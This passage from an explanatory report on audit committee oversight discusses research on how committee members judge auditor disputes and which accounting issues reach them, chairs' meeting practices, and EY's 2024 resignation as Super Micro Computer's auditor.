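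CPAs accounted for the increase in support for the auditor. Malik writes that accounting experts always supported the auditor after the law, but greater support among CPAs does not mean that all of them did. The finding also makes fear of lawsuits after Enron a less likely explanation on its own, because we would expect such fear to have increased support among members without accounting training too. The law, or the scandals behind it, seems instead to have changed the behaviour of members who could judge the dispute for themselves.

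A change in CPAs' judgments may or may not change a committee's decision. Suppose the pump company's committee has three members, and only one is a CPA. If she now supports the correction and the other two still side with the finance chief, she will be outvoted. But they may defer to her because only she can explain why the three-year average is misleading. The experiment measured individual judgments, so it doesn't show which would happen.

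The researchers could not randomly assign members to the periods before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. The two groups contained different people, and the second had also lived through Enron, WorldCom and years of bad press about directors. The scandals may therefore have caused some of the increase even without a new law. The members also did not have to face a finance chief they had known for years. Supporting an auditor on paper had no consequences for them, whereas the pump company's members would have to accept a missed forecast and probably a fall in the share price.

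A committee can also support the auditor without exercising substantive oversight. Malik describes a theoretical model by Schöndube-Pirchegger and Schöndube in which the committee follows the auditor's judgment whatever its own information suggests, even when its members are liable for failures that come to light. If pump returns had stayed at 4% in every quarter, a committee that backed the auditor's 9% would have made the accounts worse. Many of the members whom Malsch and Couchoux interviewed would probably have backed the auditor because they had no view of their own. The experiment suggests better oversight than this, because the increase came from the members most able to disagree with the auditor.

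Other experiments have revealed motives that members might not volunteer. Malik reports that Hunton and Rose found directors with several board seats less willing than those with one to accept an auditor's recommendation to restate, or publicly correct, past accounts. A debriefing afterwards showed that the reason was possible damage to their reputations. A director who sits on four boards has more to lose from a public correction at one of them. If an interviewer had asked the same directors whether outside commitments affected their judgment, they would probably have talked about how busy they were.

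Bradley Pomeroy's experiment was more reassuring. Members investigated an accounting decision more extensively when it was more aggressive and when they had more accounting experience. Substantive overseers should behave this way, but the experiment presented the decision to members and did not test whether they would find it themselves.

### Self-report and its limits

Audit committee members tend to give high ratings to what they are responsible for. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Post-SOX Audit Quality Has Improved, Say Nation's Audit Committee Members* (2008), more than three-quarters rated overall audit quality "very good" or "excellent", and 82% said it had improved in recent years. They may have been right, but committees hire and oversee the auditors, so a member who called audits poor would also have been criticising the committee. The organisation that commissioned the survey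 represents the auditing profession, which also stood to benefit from favourable ratings.

Audit committee members sometimes admit to weaknesses in their oversight. In a survey about priorities for 2009, summarised by NC State, a significant portion were not fully satisfied with their understanding of how management was addressing many of the risks from the financial crisis. More than half were concerned that their boards had not clearly divided responsibility for overseeing major risks. These admissions deserve more weight than self-praise, but they can also be self-serving, because a member who says the accounts are too complex for any outside director has an excuse if something goes wrong.

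Comparisons between members are more reliable than averages because any exaggeration common to all members cancels out. If everyone adds two points when rating their committee's work out of ten, a committee that deserves 5 gets 7 and one that deserves 3 gets 5, but the gap between them is still correct. This makes the finding about personal ties to chief executives more reliable, unless friends of the chief executive exaggerate less than other members, which seems unlikely. Comparisons can still mislead when groups use different standards, as CPAs and other members may have done.

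Dana Hermanson also co-wrote all the American studies, including the 42 interviews, the survey on internal controls, the experiment and the survey on fraud risk. This makes the work usefully consistent, but similar assumptions about what counts as substantive may run through all of it. Brennan and Kirwan list a framework from KPMG's Audit Committee Institute as the source of best practice for the interview study. A large audit firm's idea of good oversight is probably sensible, though it may give committees more credit for working well with auditors than for doubting them.

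The most serious limit of interviews is that even truthful committee members cannot report what they do not know. If a researcher had interviewed Enron's audit committee in March 2001, the members could have mentioned their chair's accounting expertise, their private sessions with Andersen and the annual review of the finance chief's partnerships that they had just completed. The committee would have sounded more substantive than most. But the members did not know that the list of partnership deals was incomplete, so they could not have told the researcher.

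More specific questions would help somewhat. A researcher could ask each member to name the last document the committee requested that management had not offered, or the last figure that changed because of a meeting. Enron's committee members would have struggled to answer well about the partnerships, since they had never asked for the approval sheets. Specific answers are also easier to check against what the finance chief and the auditor remember.

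Checking members' accounts against the minutes of their meetings would be better still, but listed companies do not publish minutes. The dissertation *Effect of audit committee deliberations on financial reporting quality* uses audit committee minutes from American universities, many of which make them available. It justifies the comparison by arguing that universities increasingly operate like businesses. But universities have no shareholders and no earnings forecast to meet, so their audit committees rarely face the pressure a finance chief feels when earnings are $182 million and the forecast requires $192 million.

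## Which accounting issues reach the committee

Audit committee members can describe only the accounting judgments that reach them, and the finance chief and audit partner may settle others between themselves. In *Boundary Spanning and Gatekeeping Roles of UK Audit Committees*, Beattie, Fearnley and Hines used 5,445 reports of discussions about 32 accounting issues to measure how often this happened at British listed companies in 2007. The full committee, its chair, the finance chief and the audit partner all took part in 37% of the discussions. Neither the committee nor its chair took part in 35%.

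### The 2007 survey

The 498 respondents were 130 committee chairs, 149 finance chiefs and 219 audit partners. Under the UK's governance code, committees had to review the significant judgments in the accounts and discuss resolved and unresolved issues with the auditor, or the company had to explain why they hadn't. Respondents ticked boxes to show who had been involved in each issue that came up in the latest financial year.

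| Who took part | Discussions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full committee, chair, finance chief and audit partner | 2,008 | 37% |
| Full committee, in any other combination | 1,187 | 22% |
| Chair without the full committee | 327 | 6% |
| Finance chief and audit partner only | 1,536 | 28% |
| Finance chief or audit partner, with none of the others | 387 | 7% |

The full committee therefore took part in 59% of the discussions, and the 37% figure considerably understates its involvement. In many of the "other combinations", the chair probably took part as an ordinary member and the respondent left the chair's box blank.

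A partner's brief advice about a new accounting standard and a month of argument over revenue each counted as one discussion. The finance chief and the chair of the same company could also both report the same discussion. The percentages therefore show how widely people consulted the committee, but not whether they consulted it about the most important issues.

### Awareness and involvement

Beattie and colleagues distinguish between awareness of a discussion and involvement in it. Audit committee chairs showed the most awareness, reporting discussions of 11.6 issues on average, compared with 10.9 for audit partners and 10.4 for finance chiefs. But the chairs said that neither they nor the committee had taken part in 21% of the discussions they reported, or roughly 300.

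The three groups did not come from matched companies, so similar averages do not prove that the chairs knew about the same discussions as everyone else. Among partners, 31% reported a discussion of fraud or illegal acts, compared with only 20% of chairs. But 33% of chairs reported a discussion of corrections to earlier years' accounts, compared with 13% of partners. Chairs are unlikely to know about such corrections when the auditors do not, so some of these differences are probably noise. The researchers did not survey the other committee members, who may have known much less than the chair.

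### Differences by issue, company and respondent

Involvement varied widely between issues. The table gives some examples.

| Issue | Respondents who reported a discussion | Discussions without the committee or its chair |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends from subsidiaries | 18% | 62% |
| Separating expenses before and after an acquisition | 20% | 56% |
| Transactions with related parties, such as directors | 17% | 49% |
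| Revenue recognition | 54% | 31% |
| Liabilities and provisions | 52% | 26% |
| Goodwill and other intangible assets | 60% | 23% |
| Whether the company can stay in business | 24% | 21% |
| Fraud and illegal acts | 23% | 17% |

Most of this ordering is sensible. A dividend from a subsidiary moves money within the group and rarely causes controversy. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Appendix to Consultation Draft Revised Guidance on Audit Committees* (2012) warns that committees should not do work that belongs to management or the auditors, because this could undermine management's or the auditors' responsibility for it. A committee that joined every discussion of leases would also have less time to consider goodwill.

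The figure for related parties is more troubling, since this category would have included Enron's deals with Fastow's partnerships. Many related-party transactions are trivial, like renting a car park from a director's cousin. But if the finance chief decides which ones are trivial, the committee has to trust his judgment about deals that may involve his colleagues or himself.

Beattie and colleagues were most concerned about fraud, because the code made internal financial controls the committee's responsibility. Their 17% is only about 20 discussions, and some may have concerned small thefts, but telling the chair would still have been easy.

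Committees at smaller companies were less involved. Neither the committee nor its chair took part in 41% of discussions at companies outside the 350 largest, compared with 32% at the 350 largest. Chairs at the smaller companies were also more likely to act without the other members. The size of the audit firm made little difference.

Respondents' answers varied more with their jobs than with the size of their companies. Finance chiefs said that the committee and its chair were both absent from 45% of discussions, and audit partners said 38%, but committee chairs said only 21%. The chairs came from slightly larger companies, which explains less than one percentage point of the gap. Beattie and colleagues suggest that chairs are more conscious of their responsibilities and so remember more involvement. Finance chiefs may also forget that the committee later discussed a matter they had already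 settled. The overall figure of 35% averages these conflicting recollections, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as a fifth or as high as nearly a half.

The same researchers also asked about audit matters, such as how the auditors plan and finish their work. Of those discussions, 25% involved neither the committee nor its chair. The researchers think the code may explain the difference, because it set out the committee's duties towards the audit in detail but its duties towards the accounts in more general terms.

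British committees may have become more involved since 2007. Beattie and colleagues cite KPMG surveys in which 50% of UK members in 2010, and 75% in 2013, said they examined the assumptions behind management's main estimates in depth. Because members were describing their own diligence, the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Two readings of early agreement

*Briefing*, an earlier report on the survey (Beattie, Fearnley and Hines, 2008), shows that many discussions between the finance chief and the audit partner did not become negotiations, in which people with conflicting views make concessions. For revenue recognition, 54% of partners and 54% of chairs reported a discussion, but only 14% of partners and 5% of chairs reported a negotiation.

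When management and the auditor settle a disagreement early, they may be filtering what the committee sees. They agree on a position, perhaps after the audit partner has made concessions, and present it to the members as the only reasonable one. The members then approve a figure without knowing that another was considered. American auditors described the same habit of settling early, and some of the finance chiefs in Spira's study could also vet the auditors' paper.

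Gendron and Bédard, in *On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness* (2006), offer an explanation more flattering to the committee, that its power forces the finance chief and the audit partner to settle. A finance chief with a weak argument would rather concede in private than lose in front of directors who can influence his career, and the partner does not want to look unable to handle the client. A British case study by Turley and Zaman, which Beattie and colleagues summarise, similarly found that people could use the committee as a threat without a formal hearing.

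Fear of the committee gives both sides a reason to agree but does not determine what they agree on, which is the weak point in this argument. If the partner fears an open dispute more than the finance chief does, they will settle close to the finance chief's figure. The threat also depends on how the committee's members would handle a dispute. In the Malaysian study by Salleh and Stewart that Brennan and Kirwan review, committees gathered information, gave advice and generally avoided taking sides. A finance chief has less to fear from a committee that mediates than from one that usually backs the auditor.

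One result of the British survey fits filtering fairly well. The researchers asked whether the most important issues had raised the possibility of a qualified opinion, in which the auditor publicly objects to part of the accounts. Partners reported 36 such cases, finance chiefs seven and chairs one. Adjusted for group size, partners reported them more than 20 times as often as chairs. Beattie and colleagues infer that chairs and finance chiefs did not realise how close they had come to a qualified opinion. Some partners may have considered one only briefly and told nobody, but chairs would presumably want to know about those cases too.

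The same survey offers some evidence that committees have power. An audit partner wrote that his team resolved issues through the year, which left no surprises to negotiate. Beattie and colleagues thought that committees had encouraged this, and an earlier survey had found less negotiation at companies that had a committee. But we would expect less negotiation under either explanation, because an auditor who gives in early has no need to negotiate. One chair described the finance chief, the partner and himself as a threesome who "watch each other but primarily to protect each other's backs", which leaves it unclear who was protecting the shareholders.

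The researchers' later interviews about 47 issues at nine British companies provide better support. Finance chiefs and audit partners were keen to bring an agreed position to the chair or the committee. None of the outcomes broke the accounting rules, and their quality was markedly better than in a set of cases from before committees gained a larger role. However, auditors also faced new independent inspections, which gave them another reason to stand firm. The researchers also found that a strong culture of compliance prevented the very best reporting.

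### Evidence that would separate them

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know both who gave way and how the estimate turned out. Suppose the pump company's finance chief and audit partner, who began with estimated return rates of 4% and 9%, settle on 5% before the meeting. Revenue is then $190 million, the minimum the company had told investors to expect. If distributors later return 8% of the pumps, revenue should have been $184 million, and the agreed estimate overstated it by $6 million.

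One bad estimate proves little, since returns are uncertain. But across a few hundred settlements, honest mistakes should go in both directions. If the agreed figures usually turned out too favourable to management, the committee's power would not be forcing proper settlements, even if its members believed it was.

Researchers could also compare settlements before and after a company appoints a more demanding chair. If the committee's power matters, the agreed figures should move closer to what later proves correct, even though the meetings stay quiet. Comparing different companies is less reliable, because honest executives may be more willing to recruit demanding chairs.

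Beattie and colleagues asked whether discussions had changed the accounts. For revenue recognition, 15% of partners, 8% of chairs and 6% of finance chiefs reported a change to the numbers. These answers show that private discussions can change the numbers, but not whether the changes made the accounts more accurate or whether anyone made them with the committee in mind.

Audit inspectors could probably study this more closely than academics can, by comparing the disagreements in the auditor's files with the papers the committee received. A disagreement missing from those papers would not prove that the settlement was bad. But a committee that never learns what each side conceded cannot tell whether its power affects settlements, and a finance chief who notices this has less reason to fear the committee. Occasional refusals, like the one at Runic, would keep the threat credible.

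### The risk of losing face

People who want the committee to know about a disagreement may still be reluctant to have that disagreement in the meeting. Compernolle (2011), in *Fonctionnement et efficacité du comité d'audit*, drew on 59 interviews with people who attended audit committees at 32 companies in the CAC 40, the main index of large French companies. She found that the risk of losing face strongly influenced how they behaved. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. People present an image of themselves to an audience and lose face when something in the performance contradicts it.

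Before the committee, a finance chief presents an image of being in command of the figures, and an audit partner one of being independent and technically sound. An open argument between them threatens both images, because it will show that at least one of them was wrong or gave way. *Communication of the external auditor with the audit committee* (Compernolle, 2018) reports that auditors and finance chiefs spend a lot of time together beforehand making sure they will tell the committee consistent stories. Committee members expect the auditor to be transparent, but the auditor is also expected to help the managers save face. An auditor who reveals too much can damage the relationship with the finance chief.

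Compernolle and Richard (2009), in *The "Generalized Other" or How to Make its Voice Heard*, quote an auditor who said that management at one company disliked hearing him discuss complicated technical questions in front of the committee, because "badly informed" members might contradict a solution that he and the company had already agreed on. He found this tiresome and thought both sides should have the confidence to defend a good solution. But he also worried that the members might question his own judgment and ask why he had said yes to the company.

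The directors were also careful about how they challenged people. One chair said that a meeting should not be a court, because people would close up like oysters. Members depended on the finance chief and the external auditors for information, so they tended to suggest changes rather than demand them. They could be blunter with internal auditors, who answered to the committee as well as to management. An external auditor said it was not rare for members to tell them that their approach on a particular point was inadequate.

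This contrast suggests that authority makes open criticism easier. French external auditors did not see themselves as accountable to the committee, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires American auditors to report to it. But legal authority does not seem to be enough, since American auditors still settled most disputes with management before going to the committee. A US committee can dismiss its auditor, but it still needs the finance chief's cooperation every quarter.

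Oversight can be substantive even when committee members are tactful. Compernolle and Richard argue that a suggestion can work because managers and auditors come to anticipate the members' reactions and censor themselves. If a member of the pump company's committee wonders aloud in March whether a three-year average is still a good guide, the finance chief may bring quarterly figures in June without anyone having had to argue for them. Compernolle likewise concluded that the committee worked largely through self-discipline, because people who had to report to it became more critical of their own work.

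Fear of embarrassment can therefore lead to either kind of early settlement, depending on how much the committee members know and how likely they are to ask questions. Compernolle heard about these pressures in interviews but could not watch the interviewees' meetings.

In interviews for a report announced by the FRC (2012), British committee chairs at major companies treated open debate and mature questioning as fundamental to an effective committee. This is easier to endorse in an interview than to practise with the finance chief present. The auditor could make it less awkward by listing every significant disagreement settled since the last meeting, with each side's original position. If the list is routine, including an item doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong. US auditors already have to report alternative accounting treatments to the committee, so members would mainly need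 to insist on hearing about disagreements that everyone else considers settled.

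## Meeting time and the work of the committee chair

Audit committees have little meeting time to spare for hearing about disagreements that everyone else considers settled. Collier found in 1992 that the average British committee met for seven hours a year. Committees now generally meet for longer, but they have more to cover, and their chairs do much of the work between meetings.

### Hours, items and minutes

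In Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report* (2025), the average quarterly meeting lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, which adds up to just under ten hours a year. Most respondents served on the boards of large listed American companies. The average was 2 hours and 44 minutes a year earlier, but the drop could easily come from a change in who answered.

Committees at very large European companies meet for about twice as long. Tapestry Networks surveyed 34 chairs in 2019, all at listed companies with revenue of at least €8 billion. They reported an average of 5.8 meetings a year lasting 3.7 hours each, or about 21 hours in total. In PwC's *Audit Committee Survey Insights 2026* (2026), which covers Danish committees, 56% of respondents reported four to six meetings a year and 14% reported more.

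None of these figures is directly comparable with Collier's. The European one covers only very large companies, and the American one excludes any extra meetings. Some committees probably hold extra meetings to review the earnings release, the company's announcement of its quarterly results. In 2022, only 48% of Deloitte's respondents said they discussed the release at the regular quarterly meeting.

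Suppose the pump company's committee holds four meetings a year of the average American length, for a total of 592 minutes, or about ten hours. Every meeting has ten standing items: the earnings release, significant estimates, the external auditor's report, internal audit, internal controls, employee complaints, legal compliance, cybersecurity, company-wide risks and a private session. Equal shares would give each item only 59 minutes a year, or about 15 minutes per meeting.

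Most items would get less than that. In 2022, 62% of Deloitte's respondents spent between 30 and 90 minutes discussing the earnings release. If the pump company's committee spends an hour on it, the other nine items get just under 10 minutes each. If four significant estimates share one of those slots, product returns get about two and a half minutes, roughly what Enron's committee could spend on each of Fastow's deals. A chair who wants half an hour on returns has to take the time from other items.

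In the 2025 American survey, 88% of members nevertheless agreed that they had enough time to cover everything on the agenda. But a committee can cover an item while discussing it only briefly. A chair quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Staying ahead of the curve* (2026) said the committee had "added more topics without adding time", so it discussed them in less depth and sometimes had to cut people off. Another called the audit committee a "dumping ground" for whatever nobody else wanted.

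In the 2025 survey, 62% of respondents said the audit committee had primary responsibility for overseeing cybersecurity, one of the newer topics, and most of these committees discussed it every quarter. *The Expanding Role of the Audit Committee Chair* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) attributes the wider role partly to new risks that nobody is clearly responsible for. A chair can refuse to take on such a risk, but then somebody has to make sure that another committee does.

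### Presentations and papers

Few members want more meetings. Only 6% of PwC's Danish respondents thought meeting more often would make their committee more effective, while 47% wanted better reporting on risks. In the 2025 American survey, 40% chose better presentations, the most popular improvement.

The Center for Audit Quality's *Voices from the Audit Committee* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 directors about how to improve meetings. According to Corporate Board Member's *Four Strategies To Enhance The Effectiveness Of Your Audit Committee Meetings*, 22 of them said presentations often left little time for discussion or questions. *Four Strategies* suggests spending a third of the time on prepared remarks and two-thirds on discussion.

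This could matter more than lengthening the meeting. If presentations take up two-thirds of a 148-minute meeting, 49 minutes remain for discussion. Following the rule would leave 99. If presentations kept their two-thirds share, the committee would have to meet for almost five hours to get 99 minutes of discussion.

Shorter presentations only work if members have read the papers, and half of PwC's respondents received more than 150 pages before each meeting. The most common page count was 150 to 200, and the most common time for preparation and attendance combined was four to six hours, apparently per meeting. At the middle of both ranges, a member has 175 pages and five hours, which leaves less than a minute per page if the meeting takes half of that time.

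PwC also reports that 94% of respondents considered the amount of material appropriate, but the question was whether the material was "sufficient", and someone who received far too much could truthfully have said yes.

Chairs have responded by asking for summaries. One told Tapestry Networks that summaries, starting with the finance chief's, could not exceed two pages. At a 2026 conference held by ICAEW, a British accountancy body, participants acknowledged that too much documentation could weaken oversight. Chairs increasingly asked management to concentrate on key messages and matters of judgment.

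Summaries save time, but they let management decide what is important. In the ceremonial version of the pump company's meeting, the auditor's higher estimate was on page 31 of a report, and a member who relies on summaries is even less likely to see it. The chair could ask the auditor for a separate summary. Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality suggest encouraging management to highlight close calls and changes since the previous period. This would also help if management does it honestly.

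Deadlines give members more time to read. One committee refuses to hear any presentation that arrives less than 48 hours before the meeting. This rule is sensible for routine papers, but it could backfire if late items are dropped from the agenda, because a finance chief could then avoid a subject by submitting the paper late.

Giving the chair papers early can also mean that the other members see only a revised version. European chairs told Tapestry Networks that they wanted papers early enough to raise questions, so that management could revise the papers before the meeting. If the chair's questions lead the finance chief to drop a weak argument, the committee gets a better paper but doesn't learn that the finance chief first relied on that argument.

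### What experienced chairs do

The European chairs in the 2019 survey spent an average of 86 hours a year on committee work outside meetings, about four times as long as they spent in meetings. A Danish member who spends five hours on each of five meetings, including preparation, would work 25 hours in total. The comparison is rough because the European companies are so large, but chairs probably know much more than their colleagues. The other members therefore depend on both the chair and management for information.

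*How Audit Committee Chairs Address Information-Processing Barriers* (Free, Trotman and Trotman, 2021) draws on interviews with 24 experienced chairs at leading Australian listed companies. It treats the committee as a group whose members have to gather information, share it and elaborate on it (work out together what it implies), and who can fail at any of these. One member of the pump company's committee might know from another board that distributors' warehouses are full and never mention it, or might mention it without anyone connecting it to the 4% estimate.

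Free and colleagues identified six mechanisms that chairs used against such failures:

- choosing the committee's members
- holding pre-meetings
- handling disagreements between management and the auditor
- running the formal meeting
- promoting scepticism
- selecting the external auditor

Chairs in other countries have described similar methods in enough detail to show how they work and where they can go wrong.

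### Members who look at different things

A committee whose members share the same background may miss problems that none of them knows how to recognise. Many chairs in Tapestry Networks' discussions preferred members with broad experience and brought in outside experts as needed. They were wary of appointing specialists, partly because the other members may leave all the questions to the specialist. If the only accountant on the committee is satisfied with the estimate of returns, the other members might not test it.

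Members also choose what to pay attention to. Oriane Couchoux, who had also studied Canadian members with Bertrand Malsch, interviewed 21 of them between May 2018 and June 2019, 14 of them CPAs. Sprott School of Business' *Navigating knowledge and ignorance in the boardroom* summarises the three styles of oversight she found. Observing members took a hands-off approach to accounting issues and concentrated on future plans or resource allocation. Inspecting members spent much of their time checking financial disclosures for accuracy and compliance. Storytelling members wanted the reports to be clear and easy for shareholders to read.

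At the pump company, an inspecting member would be most likely to ask for quarterly return rates. A storytelling member might improve the sentence that explains the 4% estimate without asking whether 4% is right. An observing member who asks how the company plans to keep its new distributors could be the first to hear about the generous terms.

Members tended to use the style that best matched their earlier careers, though some combined styles. A chair can therefore partly predict what a candidate will examine. The styles may help explain why studies disagree about whether audit committees make a difference, since two committees with the same hours and credentials could scrutinise the accounts very differently. Couchoux's interviews do not establish whether a mixture of styles improves the committee's work or creates hidden conflicts.

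### Pre-meetings and disputes

The main reason to hold pre-meetings is to make better use of meeting time. A chair who has already gone through the papers with the finance chief can tell which items need half an hour and which need five minutes. Pre-meetings also bring up problems while someone can still act on them. One chair in *Staying ahead of the curve* always asked the finance chief and the auditor to raise issues well in advance, because in the meeting itself "it's too late".

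Pre-meetings carry the risk that management will persuade the chair before the other members discuss an issue. In Spira's study, Runic's finance chief used them for this purpose. A chair who has spent an hour hearing why 4% is reasonable may allot the item five minutes and introduce it as uncontroversial, persuading the other members on the finance chief's behalf.

Speaking to the audit partner separately, and preferably first, is a fairly easy safeguard for the chair. It works less well if the partner and the finance chief have already agreed on the matter, as they often have. The chair can ask what each side originally wanted, but a chair who mainly wants to avoid surprises may accept the agreement.

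Pre-meetings can keep information from the rest of the committee even when they are held in good faith. One European chair told Tapestry Networks that regular contact with management meant the committee's financial experts had their questions answered before the meeting. The chair considered this more efficient, but the members without financial expertise, who probably most needed to hear the answers, were absent from those conversations.

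Some chairs let other members join the preparation. One spent a year training a successor, who attended every pre-meeting and heard the chair's reasons for each decision. Having another member present also makes it harder for the finance chief to tell the chair one thing and the committee another. Joint preparation takes more of the members' time, so it probably makes most sense for the few items on which people are likely to disagree.

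### The agenda and the discussion

The European chairs said they were responsible for their committees' agendas, although management sometimes wrote a draft for the chair to revise. Many turned the committee's charter, which lists its duties, into a calendar for the coming year. A calendar prevents internal audit from being left off the schedule unnoticed. But management usually helps write it, which may give the finance chief influence over a whole year's meetings. A calendar written in January also leaves no time to discuss a jump in returns in September unless the chair keeps some time free or calls a special session.

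The order of agenda items matters when meetings overrun. Some chairs put the most pressing subject first, while others start with routine items that long discussions would otherwise crowd out. One chair moved internal audit to the top because the committee struggled to get through its agenda. This protects time for internal audit but leaves less for whatever comes last.

A chair who controls the agenda can also dominate the meeting. Several chairs admitted that members sometimes left all the questions to them, or that a discussion shifted as soon as the chair took a position. They recommended asking for other members' views before giving their own. One asked a talkative member not to always speak first, and another told passive members to ask questions or expect to answer some. Before each meeting, a third asked the other outside directors to name three points that stood out in the board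 papers, which also showed who had read them.

When time is short, asking every member to speak can leave too little time for answers. If the committee has ten minutes for the estimate of returns and five members speak for two minutes each, the finance chief has no time to answer, and the committee hears a range of views without testing any of them. Balanced participation is more useful on a few difficult subjects than on every item.

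### Scepticism

A sceptical member wants evidence before accepting what management says. Nearly all respondents to the 2025 American survey agreed that committee members asked challenging questions. Yet in Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, better discussion and challenge was the leading opportunity for improvement, with 41% putting it in their top three. These answers are compatible if members ask hard questions but do not follow them up, or if they simply want good meetings to be better.

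Chairs rely on the finance chief for information, so they cannot be permanently hostile. One chair described the ideal as a trusting relationship "strong enough to be confrontational at times". Another, quoted in the 2025 report, advised chairs to be a "mentor and ally" to finance chiefs and heads of internal audit, particularly new ones. This advice is riskier, because a chair who has spent two years helping a finance chief succeed will find it harder to conclude that that person's estimate is misleading.

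Some chairs look for evidence themselves. One told Tapestry Networks about occasionally putting a false transaction into the company's system to see whether the controls would catch it, which the chair called "mystery shopping". This produces information that management has not prepared, though it comes close to doing internal audit's job. Another committee holds one extra meeting a year as a site visit. At the pump company, members who visited a distributor might notice rows of unsold pumps, unless management had chosen the distributor.

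Some committees also ask executives to evaluate the committee. One chair said that including the chief executive and the finance chief had uncovered issues the members didn't know about. But a finance chief has a reason to give a low mark to a committee that keeps asking for quarterly data, so the members should read the comments and largely ignore the scores.

### Private sessions and internal audit

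If private sessions happen only on request, asking for one signals that something is wrong. One committee therefore decided to set aside time for a private session at every meeting. In the 2019 European survey, 68% of chairs said they held an executive session at every meeting, but such sessions can include the chief executive or the finance chief. The committees met the external auditor without management only 2.6 times a year on average, or at fewer than half of their meetings.

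Most chairs in the 2025 discussions preferred to hold the session at the end, when members can compare impressions. A session at the start can establish what the members want to concentrate on, and it is less likely to be cut if the meeting overruns. One chair kept a list of people the committee wanted to hear from and invited two of them each time, so the members were not limited to the usual presenters.

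Several European chairs warned that people might hold an issue back from the main meeting to raise it privately. The finance chief then cannot answer the criticism, and the members cannot compare the two accounts. Private sessions also depend on somebody being willing to speak. Andersen's partners had regular opportunities to tell Enron's committee about their doubts, but they reassured the committee instead.

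Direct contact with internal audit gives the chair a source of information inside the company. One chair received the internal auditors' presentation in advance and called them with questions. Another invited the whole committee to an annual lunch with the head of internal audit and the staff who report directly to the head. The lunch is a good idea because junior staff may mention something their manager has left out, although few will criticise the manager while the manager is present.

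Internal auditors may also have quarrels with the people they complain about, as Runic's head of internal audit did. A chair who hears such complaints by telephone has to decide whether they are true, and the other members may never learn of them. The chair should usually bring anything important back to the committee, even if this makes the auditor less candid in the next call.

### Choosing and judging the auditor

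A good auditor can partly make up for a committee's lack of time, but choosing one takes many hours. Committees whose European chairs had led an audit tender since 2016 spent an average of 16 hours meeting about it, about three-quarters of their usual meeting time for a whole year. The chair spent nearly 22 more hours on it. A committee that cannot find this time has a strong reason to let management do the work.

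Judging the current auditor is quicker, but it often relies on the opinions of the people the auditor checks. In the PCAOB's conversations with more than 250 chairs, 81% said they assessed their auditor at least once a year. They most often mentioned doing this through regular discussions with management and committee members.

The regulator's inspection reports are a more independent source, and 65% of the chairs had read the latest report on their audit firm or looked at information on the PCAOB's website. But many relied mainly on the audit firm's own presentation of its inspection results, which the firm may be tempted to describe favourably, much as a finance chief may be when summarising a disputed estimate.

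### Whether any of this improves oversight

There is little evidence that these remedies lead to better accounts. Free and colleagues interviewed experienced chairs at leading companies, who are a good source on techniques, but chairs whose committees failed may have used the same ones. Enron's committee, for example, had an expert chair, agenda calls with management and private sessions with the auditor.

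The surveys mostly measure whether members are satisfied. Their sponsors also have an interest in the answers, since EY supports Tapestry Networks' work and the Center for Audit Quality represents auditors. That is a reason for some caution about advice to treat the auditor as an ally, though not for doubting the figures on meeting time.

The closest thing to evidence on outcomes is Castonguay's doctoral thesis at the University of Tennessee on "overboarded" committees, whose members sit on many boards. In the decade after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies whose committees were more overboarded had fewer misstatements in their accounts. Castonguay argues that these committees compensated by paying for more audit work or retaining better auditors.

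If this is right, a committee can partly replace its own hours with the auditor's. But directors in high demand may be more capable, or may choose companies with better accounts. Researchers can also count only the misstatements that somebody discovers. The results of Dhaliwal and colleagues point somewhat the other way, since they favoured accounting experts with fewer board seats. Neither study tests whether pre-meetings, private sessions or an agenda controlled by the chair help.

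An experiment could test at least some of these remedies. Free and colleagues thought their findings had important implications for designing future experiments. The earlier experiment on disputed corrections measured only individual judgments, but researchers could ask groups of experienced directors to decide on the pump company's returns. The finance chief would brief half of the chairs beforehand, and the audit partner the other half. If the groups whose chairs had spoken to the finance chief approved 4% much more often, a chair's choice of whom to call first would matter a lot.

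## Super Micro Computer and committees under a powerful chief executive

Calling the audit partner first does a committee little good if its members will not stand up to the chief executive afterwards. In October 2024, EY (Ernst & Young) resigned as external auditor of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, after questioning whether anyone there oversaw the chief executive independently. Less than six weeks later, a special committee of the board reported that the audit committee had shown appropriate independence. The dispute was about how the members behaved, which the legal tests of independence do not measure.

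Charles Liang, Supermicro's chief executive, president and chairman, had founded the company more than 30 years earlier with his wife, Sara Liu, and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). In 2017 the audit committee investigated the company's sales and revenue practices, and several people then resigned. Nasdaq temporarily delisted the shares. In 2020 Supermicro paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation of its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief.

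### What EY and the special committee had seen

EY was conducting its first audit of Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*. In late July 2024, EY raised concerns with the audit committee about governance, transparency and internal control over financial reporting. The board formed the special committee in response. EY received that committee's interim findings on 2 October and resigned on 24 October.

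EY said in its letter that recent information had left it unable to rely on representations by management and the audit committee, and "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that information that emerged during the review had also led EY to question the company's commitment to integrity and whether oversight was independent of Liang and other managers.

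Representations are statements that people at a company make to its auditor. An auditor can check an invoice, but it has to take somebody's word that the sales staff have made no secret promises to customers. Once it stops believing the people who give such assurances, checking more invoices does not help much.

In its *Form 10-Q*, Supermicro objected that much of the audit and the special committee's review were unfinished when EY left. Apart from what it had described in an October filing, the company also reported no "disagreements" with EY, which the SEC defines as disputes over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that are serious enough for an auditor to mention in its report. EY seems to have lost faith in people at the company rather than rejected a particular figure in the accounts.

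According to Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024), the special committee's lawyers and forensic accountants spent more than 11,500 hours on the review, collected over nine million documents and interviewed 68 people. They examined 52 sales, including two that EY had singled out, and did not disagree with how the company had recognised revenue. The special committee had no "substantial concerns" about the integrity of senior management or the audit committee, and concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation.

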